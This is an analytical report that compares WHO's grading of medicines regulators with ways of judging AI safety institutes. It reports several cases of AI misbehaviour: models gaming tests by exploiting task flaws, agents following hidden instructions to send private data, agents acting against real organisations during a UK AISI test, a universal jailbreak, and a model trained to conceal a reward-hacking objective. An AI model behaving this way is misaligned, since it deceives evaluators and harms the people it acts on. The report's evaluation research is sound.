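Participants repeatedly mentioned the workload. One, from a regulator on the transitional list, called the evaluation "a very heavy process" but said the reasons for this were understandable. Staff had to gather material from several departments while keeping up their normal work, and some found the wording of the indicators hard to interpret. In some countries, confidentiality laws made it difficult to share what WHO asked for. These accounts came from the regulators of Switzerland, South Korea, the European Union, Croatia and the United States,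 which could manage without outside money. A poorer agency would have to take reviewers off their dossiers for months, so the work of proving competence could keep competent regulators off the list.

Concerns about **political pressure** came mostly from WHO itself. Besides the lobbying by politicians and manufacturers, its staff described how hard it was to keep politics out of technical judgements. The study doesn't establish whether WHO ever gave in. South Korea's first listing, which left out marketing authorization for medicines, and Indonesia's narrow one suggest that WHO can refuse at least part of what a government wants. A partial listing is also a convenient compromise, because the government can announce a listing and WHO can leave out whatever it couldn't support.

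Purchasers worried about partial listings, which are hard to keep track of. At the end of 2024 this was still a minor problem, because nearly all the listings were complete. It will grow if more regulators are listed as Indonesia's was, for only one type of product and some functions. The current list is a 21-page document, and the study recommends a searchable database.

A change in WHO's rules adds to the risk of confusion. According to Salvati, an expert committee decided in October 2024 that "SRA" in all earlier WHO guidance would be read as "WLA" once the last SRA had moved to the new list, which happened in December 2025. This is harmless for regulators with a complete listing, but a buyer that simply replaces "SRA" with "WLA" in its own purchasing rules might accept an Indonesian antibiotic because Indonesia's regulator is listed for vaccines.

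Even within WHO, an official in a regional office was "not yet convinced that there is sufficient clarity" about how listed authorities could help to establish reliance. WHO has since credited listed authorities and its procedure for sharing assessments with the quick approval of lenacapavir in six African countries in 2025, including Zambia (12 working days) and Zimbabwe (18). This is good evidence that reliance saves time but poor evidence for the new list in particular, because the assessment behind WHO's own prequalification of the drug came from EMA, which countries could already rely on under the old label.

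### Has anyone checked the grades against decisions?

A direct test would take products that several regulators had reviewed independently and count how often each regulator missed a problem that was discovered later. If maturity levels and listings measure competence, listed regulators and those with higher maturity levels should miss fewer problems.

No published study appears to have done this. The closest to a survey of the field is *Benchmarking Drug Regulatory Systems for Capacity Building*, by researchers at the University of Macau. They searched six databases for work published up to November 2022, found 956 records and kept 43 studies, 11 of which used the GBT. Most of the 43 describe regulatory systems, compare their procedures or measure how long reviews take, and ten relied on questionnaires. One Chinese study from 2015 examined how regulators' capabilities relate to their performance,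 but WHO didn't introduce the GBT until the following year.

The Macau researchers concluded that evidence on whether benchmarking improves regulators "remained underreported". That question is easier to answer than whether a grade predicts good decisions. Their search also ended before WHO had listed any regulators, so it could not have found any later research on listings. Broojerdi and colleagues recommended impact studies after three years of operation, which would have been 2025 if counted from the launch.

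The lack of a study doesn't mean the grades are wrong. A study would be hard to do because serious mistakes are rare and take years to emerge, and confidential dossiers make fair comparisons difficult. Without one, the case for the new list rests on the design of the evaluation and on three kinds of indirect evidence.

### When the FDA and EMA review the same drug

If two expert teams work separately and usually reach the same answer, that is some reason to trust both. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020) covers 107 applications submitted to both agencies. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the drug in more than 90% of cases. When they disagreed, the most common reason was that they had drawn different conclusions about how well the drug worked. In other cases, they had received different clinical data.

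This level of agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because both agencies approve most applications. If each independently approved 90% of applications at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If each approved 95%, they would agree about 90% of the time. The share of drugs refused by one agency that the other also refused would be more informative.

The two teams aren't fully independent either. They discuss scientific questions with each other and work from much the same company data, so both could miss a flaw that the company had hidden well. The people who compared the agencies also worked for them.

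But some disagreement is compatible with competence. Two good reviewers can accept the same facts and differ on how much risk a patient should bear for a modest benefit. Random approval is also an unfair picture of what these agencies do, since their published reports give detailed reasons that outsiders can check. The comparison modestly supports the view that these two former SRAs are competent. It doesn't help us judge whether the new list is a better guide to competent regulators than the old one, because both agencies are on both lists and the study included no unlisted regulator.

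### Poisoned syrups and the scope of a grade

In 2022 about 70 children in The Gambia died of kidney injury. WHO linked the deaths to an Indian manufacturer's syrups, which contained the toxic industrial chemicals diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. The Indian government disputed the finding. In Indonesia that year, locally made syrups with the same contaminants killed about 200 children. In 2025 another contaminated syrup killed more than 20 children in India.

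India and Indonesia were both at maturity level 3 when the 2022 deaths occurred, so that rating did not mean that their medicines were well regulated.

But both grades covered only vaccines, according to WHO's transitional list. WHO had not graded how either country regulated cough syrup, so the deaths don't show that its grades were wrong. The failures also had little to do with reviewing dossiers. A dossier can specify a safe ingredient, and the factory can later buy a contaminated batch. Preventing that is the job of the officials who license and inspect factories, test products and monitor the market.

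This reply is sound, but it doesn't remove all doubt about the grades. The GBT also covers the regulatory system as a whole, including its governance and resources, and the same national agency may inspect both vaccine and syrup factories, so a serious failure in one area is a reason to look harder at the other. WHO's performance evaluation also doesn't sample actual work in licensing or market surveillance, so even a listing for medicines would give limited assurance about those functions.

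A fair comparison would also need to include the failures of ungraded regulators and SRAs. The FDA, an SRA, had one in 2007 and 2008, when contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with ingredients from China, was associated with dozens of deaths in the United States. Nobody can tell from a few such cases whether graded regulators have fewer failures per product they oversee.

The syrup deaths are a much better argument for partial listings. WHO listed Indonesia's regulator in December 2025, three years after the deaths, but only for vaccines. A blanket label like the old one would have covered Indonesian syrups too. Purchasers find partial listings inconvenient, but in this case the restriction protects them.

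### A warning from pandemic scores

The COVID-19 pandemic was a rare real-world test of a set of national grades. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how prepared they were for an epidemic. Like the GBT's, its scores depended largely on whether countries had the right laws, plans and facilities. The United States ranked first and Britain second, and both then had high death tolls from COVID-19.

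Two countries are weak evidence, but a larger analysis supports the same conclusion. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared infection and fatality rates in 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either rate. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections. The scores apparently measured what governments were able to do, but much depended on what they chose to do and whether people cooperated.

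Later work complicates this. Countries with good scores tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and better systems for counting the dead. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) used estimates of all excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that better-prepared countries did have lower mortality. But the result did not hold with estimates that relied more heavily on officially reported deaths.

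The comparison with medicines regulators is loose. The course of a pandemic depends on politicians and the behaviour of millions of people, whereas a small professional team reviews a drug by following set procedures. Documented capacity should therefore predict a regulator's performance better than it predicted a country's COVID-19 deaths. But a regulator with good procedures can set them aside when a minister wants a local vaccine approved quickly. Two or three reviews completed in an ordinary year would probably not show how it behaves under that pressure.

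## What vouches for an AI safety institute's competence today?

The most visible signs of an AI safety institute's competence are its membership of an international network and the evaluations it publishes. The network has ten members, some of which have tested the same model and compared scores. The comparison exposed mistakes and large differences in method, but its purpose was to improve the members' methods, not to grade them. AI developers also decide much of what an evaluator sees, so even a skilled institute may be unable to finish its work.

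### A network of ten members

In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union set up what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, the heads of the members' institutes and offices agreed to work towards a common technical approach to research, testing and guidance.

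The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change in December 2025, along with Britain's new role as coordinator. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

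The British announcement gives the members and their aims, but not how a body joins or whether anyone checks its competence first. The founders seem to have qualified because their governments had chosen them for the job. The dates suggest that they didn't need a record of good evaluations. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, Canada officially founded its institute in November 2024, the same month as the network, and France created its own on 31 January 2025. France could draw on existing research bodies, but its institute had no work for the other members to examine when the network began.

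### How membership compares with the "stringent" label

Treating membership in the AI network as a sign of competence is a lot like relying on the old SRA label, which depended on ties to the ICH. Members use the network, like the ICH, to agree on common methods, so there is good reason to admit institutes that are still learning. Membership is therefore weak evidence that an institute does good work.

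Like the SRA label, membership doesn't show what a body is good at. A state worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks can't tell from the list which members have staff who understand hacking.

Outsiders use the SRA label and network membership differently. Large buyers wrote the SRA label into their purchasing rules, whereas the UK government presents the network as a way to share knowledge and align practice, and doesn't ask any state in its announcement to accept another member's results. A government could still use membership as buyers once used the label, for example by purchasing only AI models that a network member has tested. It would then be assuming, as those buyers did, that members are competent.

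Buyers who trusted the SRA label could at least point to the long records of agencies such as the FDA. The oldest AI safety institute opened in 2023, so a state that treated network membership as a mark of quality would have a much shorter record to rely on.

The AI network does have one advantage over the ICH as a source of evidence. Its members have tested AI models together and published what happened, including what went wrong.

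### Members with very different roles

The network had held three joint exercises by July 2025. The members' contributions give some idea of how much they differ:

| Member | Part in the joint exercises |
|---|---|
| Britain | Tested the model in the first, co-led the second, led the cybersecurity half of the third |
| Singapore | Tested the model in the first, co-led the second, led the other half of the third and ran its main tests |
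| United States | Tested the model in the first, took no part in the next two |
| European Union | Took part in the second, ran cybersecurity tests in the third |
| Australia | Contributed to the second, ran cybersecurity tests in the third and checked some of Singapore's scoring |
| South Korea | Took part in the second, tested extra models and scored results in Korean in the third |
| Canada | Took part in the second, translated tasks, scored results and analysed cybersecurity runs in the third |
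| Kenya | Took part in the second, wrote ten fraud tasks and scored results in Kiswahili in the third |

An institute may be able to do more than it did in these exercises, so this isn't a ranking. The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also built the version of one cybersecurity test that the others used in the third exercise. But running hundreds of attempts at a hacking task requires different skills from judging whether an AI system behaved safely in Kiswahili. A state relying on an institute may need either set of skills, and membership alone doesn't show which the institute has.

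Money is another difference. Canada's institute has CA$50 million for five years. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Each sum is more than twenty times the Canadian institute's five-year budget. A small institute may find it hard to hire and keep specialists when private evaluators have that much to spend.

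The members' legal powers differ as well. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. An institute without such powers has to negotiate for access. Legal powers affect how much a skilled team can find out, but they don't show that a team is skilled.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

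In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores they obtained on two public tests. One is a set of school maths problems, and the other checks whether a model can answer questions about a text and recognise when the text doesn't contain the answer.

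| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after corrections (%) | Reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes' first maths results differed by up to 6.5 points, although their methods were similar. All three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples.

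The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and in how much text it let the model produce. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, for instance if the software cuts the model off before it reaches the answer. Singapore's corrected score was almost the same as the American one.

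A state that had relied on Singapore's first result would have believed that the model got about 10% of the problems wrong, when the corrected figure was about 4%. It could not have detected the mistake from the score alone. The institutes found it only because they compared results and gave each other access to their files, which a relying state usually cannot do.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which look like standard errors for a test of about 1,300 questions. If so, the gap is about twice its standard error, and it could be due to chance or a small difference in method that nobody found.

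The reading scores differed by as much as 9.4 points, mostly because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team asked it to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four worked examples. The teams wanted to see how much these choices matter, so the lower British score is not evidence that the British institute is weaker.

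When testing for a dangerous ability, an institute that put little effort into its prompts could honestly report that a model was less capable than it really was. A state comparing reports from two institutes would need to know how hard each had tried.

The results were also easy to compare, because the institutes could score both tests against known answers. The institutes acknowledged that models already did so well on these tests that they were probably no longer informative. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon involves far more judgement, so agreement on school maths is poor evidence that three institutes would agree about biological weapons risks.

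### From chat to AI agents

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

The third exercise, whose results the network released in July 2025, was the largest up to then. It tested agents, AI systems that plan a series of steps and use tools such as a web browser or file search to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two halves.

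One half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but the agent came across a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%.

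An agent failed if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use the tools. The larger model's 54% failure rate therefore doesn't show how often it behaved dangerously. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out, so a low pass rate may partly reflect incompetence.

To score the agents' behaviour, the members had people who knew the language read each run and two other AI models judge the same runs. The AI judges disagreed with the people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. For example, when one task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, both AI judges classed the request as harmless. An institute that relied on AI judges like these to save money would probably report that models were safer than they were.

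Annotators also disagreed about whether some cases were harmful, and some were quicker to mark a case as impossible to judge. For instance, they had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Two competent institutes could answer such questions differently, so a state relying on an institute would have to check both how it defined "safe" and its score.

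Singapore ran the main tests in all nine languages in this half of the exercise. The exercise could therefore show how well people and AI judges agreed about Singapore's runs, but not whether another institute would have got the same behaviour from the same agents.

### Aligning the set-ups first

The cybersecurity half came closer to a comparison, because the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia all tested two open models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists this among the office's contributions to the network. The tasks came from two public collections of hacking puzzles, one with 40 professional-level tasks and the other with 79 easier ones.

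The three first did baseline runs to make sure their set-ups matched, then each changed different settings to see the effects. This was a sensible response to the problems of 2024, but it meant the exercise could not show whether the three would have reached the same result working separately. A relying state would need to know that, because institutes normally design their own tests.

The results did show that chance can produce disagreement. Each model had ten attempts at every task. On the easier collection, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the second did the same on 39. Two institutes that each allowed only one attempt per task could therefore disagree about many individual tasks even if they used identical software.

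Faults in the test environment were another problem. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the models ran into bugs on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. As with the maths software, evaluators could mistake a weakness in the test for a limitation of the model.

The two published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. Among other settings, the testers varied temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In the full report, Seah and colleagues say that Model E got significantly worse at high temperatures while Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. UK AISI probably swapped the letters by mistake, since the full report contains the underlying analysis.

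This is a small slip in an exercise about method, but a busy official in a relying state is more likely to read the summary than the full report. The members had also replaced the models' names with letters, so an outsider could not easily repeat the tests to check which version was right.

### Why these exercises were not exams

The institutes aimed to explore questions of method in the first exercise, and in the third they again put method ahead of the models' results. They did not set themselves a pass mark or plant a hidden ability in a model to see which institutes would find it, as the organiser of a proficiency test might.

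Cooperation also makes the exercises less useful for grading. The three institutes in the first exercise rightly helped one another find errors before they published, so the final scores reflected what the group could do together. A state that relies on one institute wants to know how good that institute is alone.

The exercises still provide some evidence about the participants. Singapore's institute published its original maths score next to the corrected one, which an organisation concerned mainly with its reputation might have avoided. France's team noticed that the AI judges were being told to work out something the testers already knew, so it wrote and tried out alternative instructions. These are signs of care, but they don't establish that either institute could find a dangerous ability in a new model.

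### What developers let an institute see

An institute can download and test an open model without asking anyone. But many of the most advanced models are closed, and an institute can examine those only with the developer's help or under a legal power to demand access.

The British institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how this can limit even a strong team. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test whether the final version of the safeguards worked.

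Finding the jailbreak is good evidence of the team's skill, and better evidence than membership of any network. The unfinished check doesn't count against the team. But a state relying on the team's work would learn only that outsiders had broken an earlier version and that the developer believed it had fixed the problem. Transformer, a publication about AI, concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI's tests are some evidence that it was safe, but the company wanted to sell the model.

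A medicines regulator can refuse authorization if a company doesn't answer its questions properly. An AI safety institute with no power to block a release can't make that threat, so two institutes with equally good staff could produce very different reports because one had better access.

### The terms for private evaluators

The clearest public evidence of what developers will allow comes from their autumn 2026 agreements with private evaluators, who work inside the companies. These evaluators are not AI safety institutes, but an institute that has to negotiate for access faces the same companies, which have the same secrets to protect.

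Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was also working with Accenture and SecureBio. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, who can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

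That right to redact can keep important evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

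METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest on unpublished evidence, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of it. A state in that position must again judge the evaluator instead of the evidence.

OpenAI set out narrower arrangements a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own subject:

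- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
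- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The two also plan an assessment of the systems that monitor the models.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI gives each group the access it needs for its assessment, which can include unreleased models, source code and training data. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

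OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the company has fallen well short. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

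OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to work more closely with them over time. The criticism still seems fair, since an ordinary employee doesn't need approval to talk to most colleagues. But an evaluator who can study unreleased models and training data may learn far more than one who can only use the finished product.

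### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who evaluates them. An invitation might show that the evaluator is competent, since a developer knows the technology and gains little from a useless report. It might also show that the developer expects the evaluator to be easy to work with. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason led to the invitation, so an institute's access to a developer is at best modest evidence of its competence.

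Developers' interest in the results makes this harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though both had publicly supported editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared losing trade secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, but the same information can be essential for judging whether a model is dangerous.

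More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. The letter says evaluators should have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, keep full editorial control, and disclose their methods and the access they had. It also says they should not do other significant business with the developer, and that redactions should be limited in time and purpose.

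Disclosing what access the testers had would help a state that relies on an institute's results as much as anything else on that list. If the institute finds no dangerous ability, the state needs to know whether the testers had the final model, enough time and a version without the usual safeguards.

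## What would a test of an AI safety institute have to measure?

An AI safety institute is reliable if it finds the dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that a model has, without reporting any it doesn't have. Much of WHO's scheme for medicines regulators could be adapted to check an institute's procedures and completed evaluations. An organiser could also test the institute more directly by training a hidden flaw into a model and seeing whether the institute finds it. Researchers have run small versions of this test, but a convincing result would take dozens of models and would go out of date quickly.

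### Existing proposals for accrediting evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for checking the private auditors of AI developers. It does not cover government institutes. Individual auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations could be accredited based on their qualified staff and quality management. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The plan models this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets.

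Staff credentials and quality management are documentary evidence, with the same weakness as a maturity level. Brundage and colleagues also suggest checking the work itself, by testing whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence and by having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. They don't specify how many audits to repeat or how much disagreement to tolerate.

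Their four "AI Assurance Levels" instead grade how much confidence a particular audit deserves. A skilled team that sees little of a developer's work can offer only low assurance, so a state relying on the team would need to know both its competence and the assurance level of each evaluation.

People who sell evaluations say their buyers face the same problem. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, adds that calling someone an expert requires something to assess them against. Both spoke to Fathom for its *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Brown and Chowdhury might profit from a credential that kept out weaker rivals, but a state choosing an institute has much the same difficulty as their clients. The Ada Lovelace Institute's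 *Going pro?* (2025) considers how AI assurance could become a profession, with training, certification and codes of conduct.

An accreditor would struggle to judge evaluators from what they publish today. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessors have no shared technical standards, so they design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

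### Carrying WHO's design across

None of these proposals would do for AI safety institutes everything that WHO's scheme does for medicines regulators. The design below is an illustration that follows WHO's steps, and no organisation has adopted it.

As in WHO's benchmarking tool, a general part would come first. It would cover the institute's legal basis, its funding and its independence, both from developers and from ministers who hope for a reassuring result. Assessors would then check seven functions:

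| Function | Documents to check | Work to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | Written reasons why each test measures the risk in question | The test questions and tasks |
| Drawing out a model's full capability | Records of the prompts, tools and budgets that testers tried | A repeat of the test with more effort |
| Testing safeguards | A description of the attacker and the effort allowed | Outside experts' attempts on the same version |
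| Interpreting results | A procedure for finding cheating, refusals and broken tasks | The raw logs behind a published score |
| Reporting | A template covering methods, access and limits | Public reports, compared with the confidential files |
| Protecting secrets | Security rules and records of who opened which files | A staged attempt to obtain test material |
| Running tests safely | Limits on what AI agents may do, and a procedure for stopping them | A live test |

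*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could supply much of the detail in the requirements for the first two functions. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure first, to check whether a test has become too easy to separate strong models, and to consider whether a model saw the questions in training. But it covers AI agents only in part, and it leaves out the interpretation of results, the testing of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people to do something. The network hasn't yet agreed on guidance for those omitted subjects, which would matter a great deal to a state worried about biological weapons.

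**Protecting secrets** means protecting the institute's tests as well as the developer's trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues point out that the questions and answers in a biosecurity test may be unsafe to publish. An institute also has to keep its tests away from developers, since a model trained on the answers would get a meaningless score. This secrecy conflicts with the network's agreed principles, which, as UK AISI presents them, call for reporting enough detail to let others replicate the results. An assessor with security clearance could ease the conflict by reading the full file and checking that the public version summarises it fairly.

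**Running tests safely** belongs on the list because of an incident in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could attack simulated computer networks. It had switched off some safety filters and connected the agents to the open internet so they could work as a real attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), counts 19 instances in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm.

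The test began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers three days later. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model was involved in two of the 19 instances, the agents' instructions did not specify how they could use the internet. To its credit, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it and published what had happened. But the incident shows that a team can be very good at finding dangerous abilities and still set up a test badly.

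WHO's four maturity levels could apply to each function. For testing safeguards, they might look like this:

- **Level 1:** staff try to get past a model's safeguards, but have no written method.
- **Level 2:** they have a method, but use it for only some models.
- **Level 3:** they use it consistently, with a defined attacker and a record of the effort they made.
- **Level 4:** they also keep track of weaknesses that others later find in models they have tested, and change their method when they have missed something.

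At level 4, the institute would start building a record of its past decisions, a kind of record that countries relying on medicines regulators lack. The grade would still depend mainly on how the institute organises its work, so a listing should also require the direct tests of competence described below. No institute has a long enough record to justify an exemption like the one WHO gave former stringent regulatory authorities.

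Each listing would cover specific risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or deception by the model. An institute with excellent hackers but no biologists could then earn a listing for cyberattacks only.

### Three requirements that a weak institute could meet

The table gives three sample requirements, invented for this report and written in the style of WHO's fact sheets. All three would belong to level 3.

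| Function | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out capability | The institute adjusts its prompts and settings on one set of tasks, reports its score on another, and records every setting it tried. | Written protocol, lists of tasks, logs |
| Interpreting results | Staff read a sample of the model's attempts, look for cheating, refusals and broken tasks, and report how these affected the score. | Written procedure, signed review forms |
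| Testing safeguards | The institute defines the attacker it has in mind, gives testers a set number of hours and reports any method that defeats the safeguards. | Attacker description, timesheets, final report |

The requirement on **drawing out capability** follows the network's guidance, which suggests using roughly 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and the rest for the final score. If testers use the same tasks for both, they may find prompts that happen to suit those tasks and overestimate the model's capability. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

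An institute could separate its tasks perfectly and still underestimate a model by allowing it too few tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test in which agents attacked simulated networks. When the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Testers who had stopped at 10 million could have kept accurate records and still reported a misleadingly low score. The assessor would have to ask why they stopped and whether the model was still improving.

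On **interpreting results**, OpenAI describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task takes a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. People then reviewed the model's attempts and found that it had sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of doing the task. When those attempts were no longer counted as successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

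A weak institute could read just as many attempts and complete every form, but recognise only the crudest cheating. Its published figure would then be about twice as high as it should be. The signed forms would not reveal how much its staff had understood, because they record only how much was read.

Timesheets also don't show how well an institute **tests safeguards**. An institute could assign junior staff to spend 100 hours on attacks that are already public, which the developer has probably blocked, and truthfully report that 100 hours of testing had found no general way past the safeguards. The UK AISI experts who defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards took six hours. According to OpenAI, they had built special software to apply their method across long conversations.

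Tighter wording would help only a little. If the rules demanded a minimum budget, institutes would have a reason to spend exactly that much. Brundage and colleagues raise this danger, known as Goodhart's law. When a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure instead of what it was meant to represent. The requirements would still be worth having. They could, for example, expose an institute whose work nobody can re-examine because it keeps no logs.

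### Re-examining finished evaluations

Experts could examine a completed AI evaluation more closely than WHO's experts examine a medicines review, because automated tests can leave a full record of what the model received and produced. The network advises evaluators to keep this record along with the model version, the settings and the exact code. An expert could recalculate the score, read the failed attempts and check whether the tasks were solvable.

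Such checks find mistakes even in published tests. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks for AI agents. The audit found 12 defects that the test's creators then confirmed. An institute that used the test without inspecting it would have mistaken some of those defects for failures by the model, or credited the model with successes it hadn't earned.

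Logs record what the testers tried but not what they failed to think of. To find that out, a second team would have to repeat the evaluation with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, and see whether it could get the model to do anything the first team couldn't. This is easy with a model that anyone can download. With a closed model, the developer would have to keep the tested version available and give a second outside team access to it.

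The assessors should choose the sample, as WHO did in Indonesia. It should include many evaluations that found nothing wrong, which states relying on the institute find the hardest to interpret. Experts from other institutes could still share the testers' blind spots.

### Giving several institutes the same model

The network's joint exercises could become a test of competence if, as the main change, each institute worked alone and submitted its results before seeing anyone else's. The organiser could use a real model without knowing its flaws in advance.

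For some questions, the results would show which institute was right. Suppose three institutes give a model the same hacking task with the same budget. Two report that the model can't do it, but the third gets it to succeed. If the success is genuine, the model has the ability and the other two missed it. Similarly, one working method of defeating a safeguard proves the safeguard is weak, however many teams failed to find it.

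The organiser would have to check each success, because the model might have cheated, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did. Each institute would also need several attempts, because a single miss would be poor evidence of incompetence. Repeatedly missing what others found would be stronger evidence.

The organiser could test interpretation separately by giving every institute the same logs and asking whether the model is dangerous. This would measure the agreement between auditors that Brundage and colleagues want to track. If two institutes disagreed, the difference couldn't come from their prompts or their access.

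Agreement between institutes would be weaker evidence, because institutes that follow the same guidance and use the same software could all miss the same ability.

### Hiding a flaw and seeing who finds it

A proficiency test avoids this problem because the organiser knows the answer. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the trainers did not intend. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

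This shows that a blind test of evaluators can work and can produce different results for different teams. But this test used only one model, so it couldn't show whether the three successful teams would usually succeed or whether the fourth was generally worse. It also included no harmless models, which are needed to identify teams that raise false alarms.

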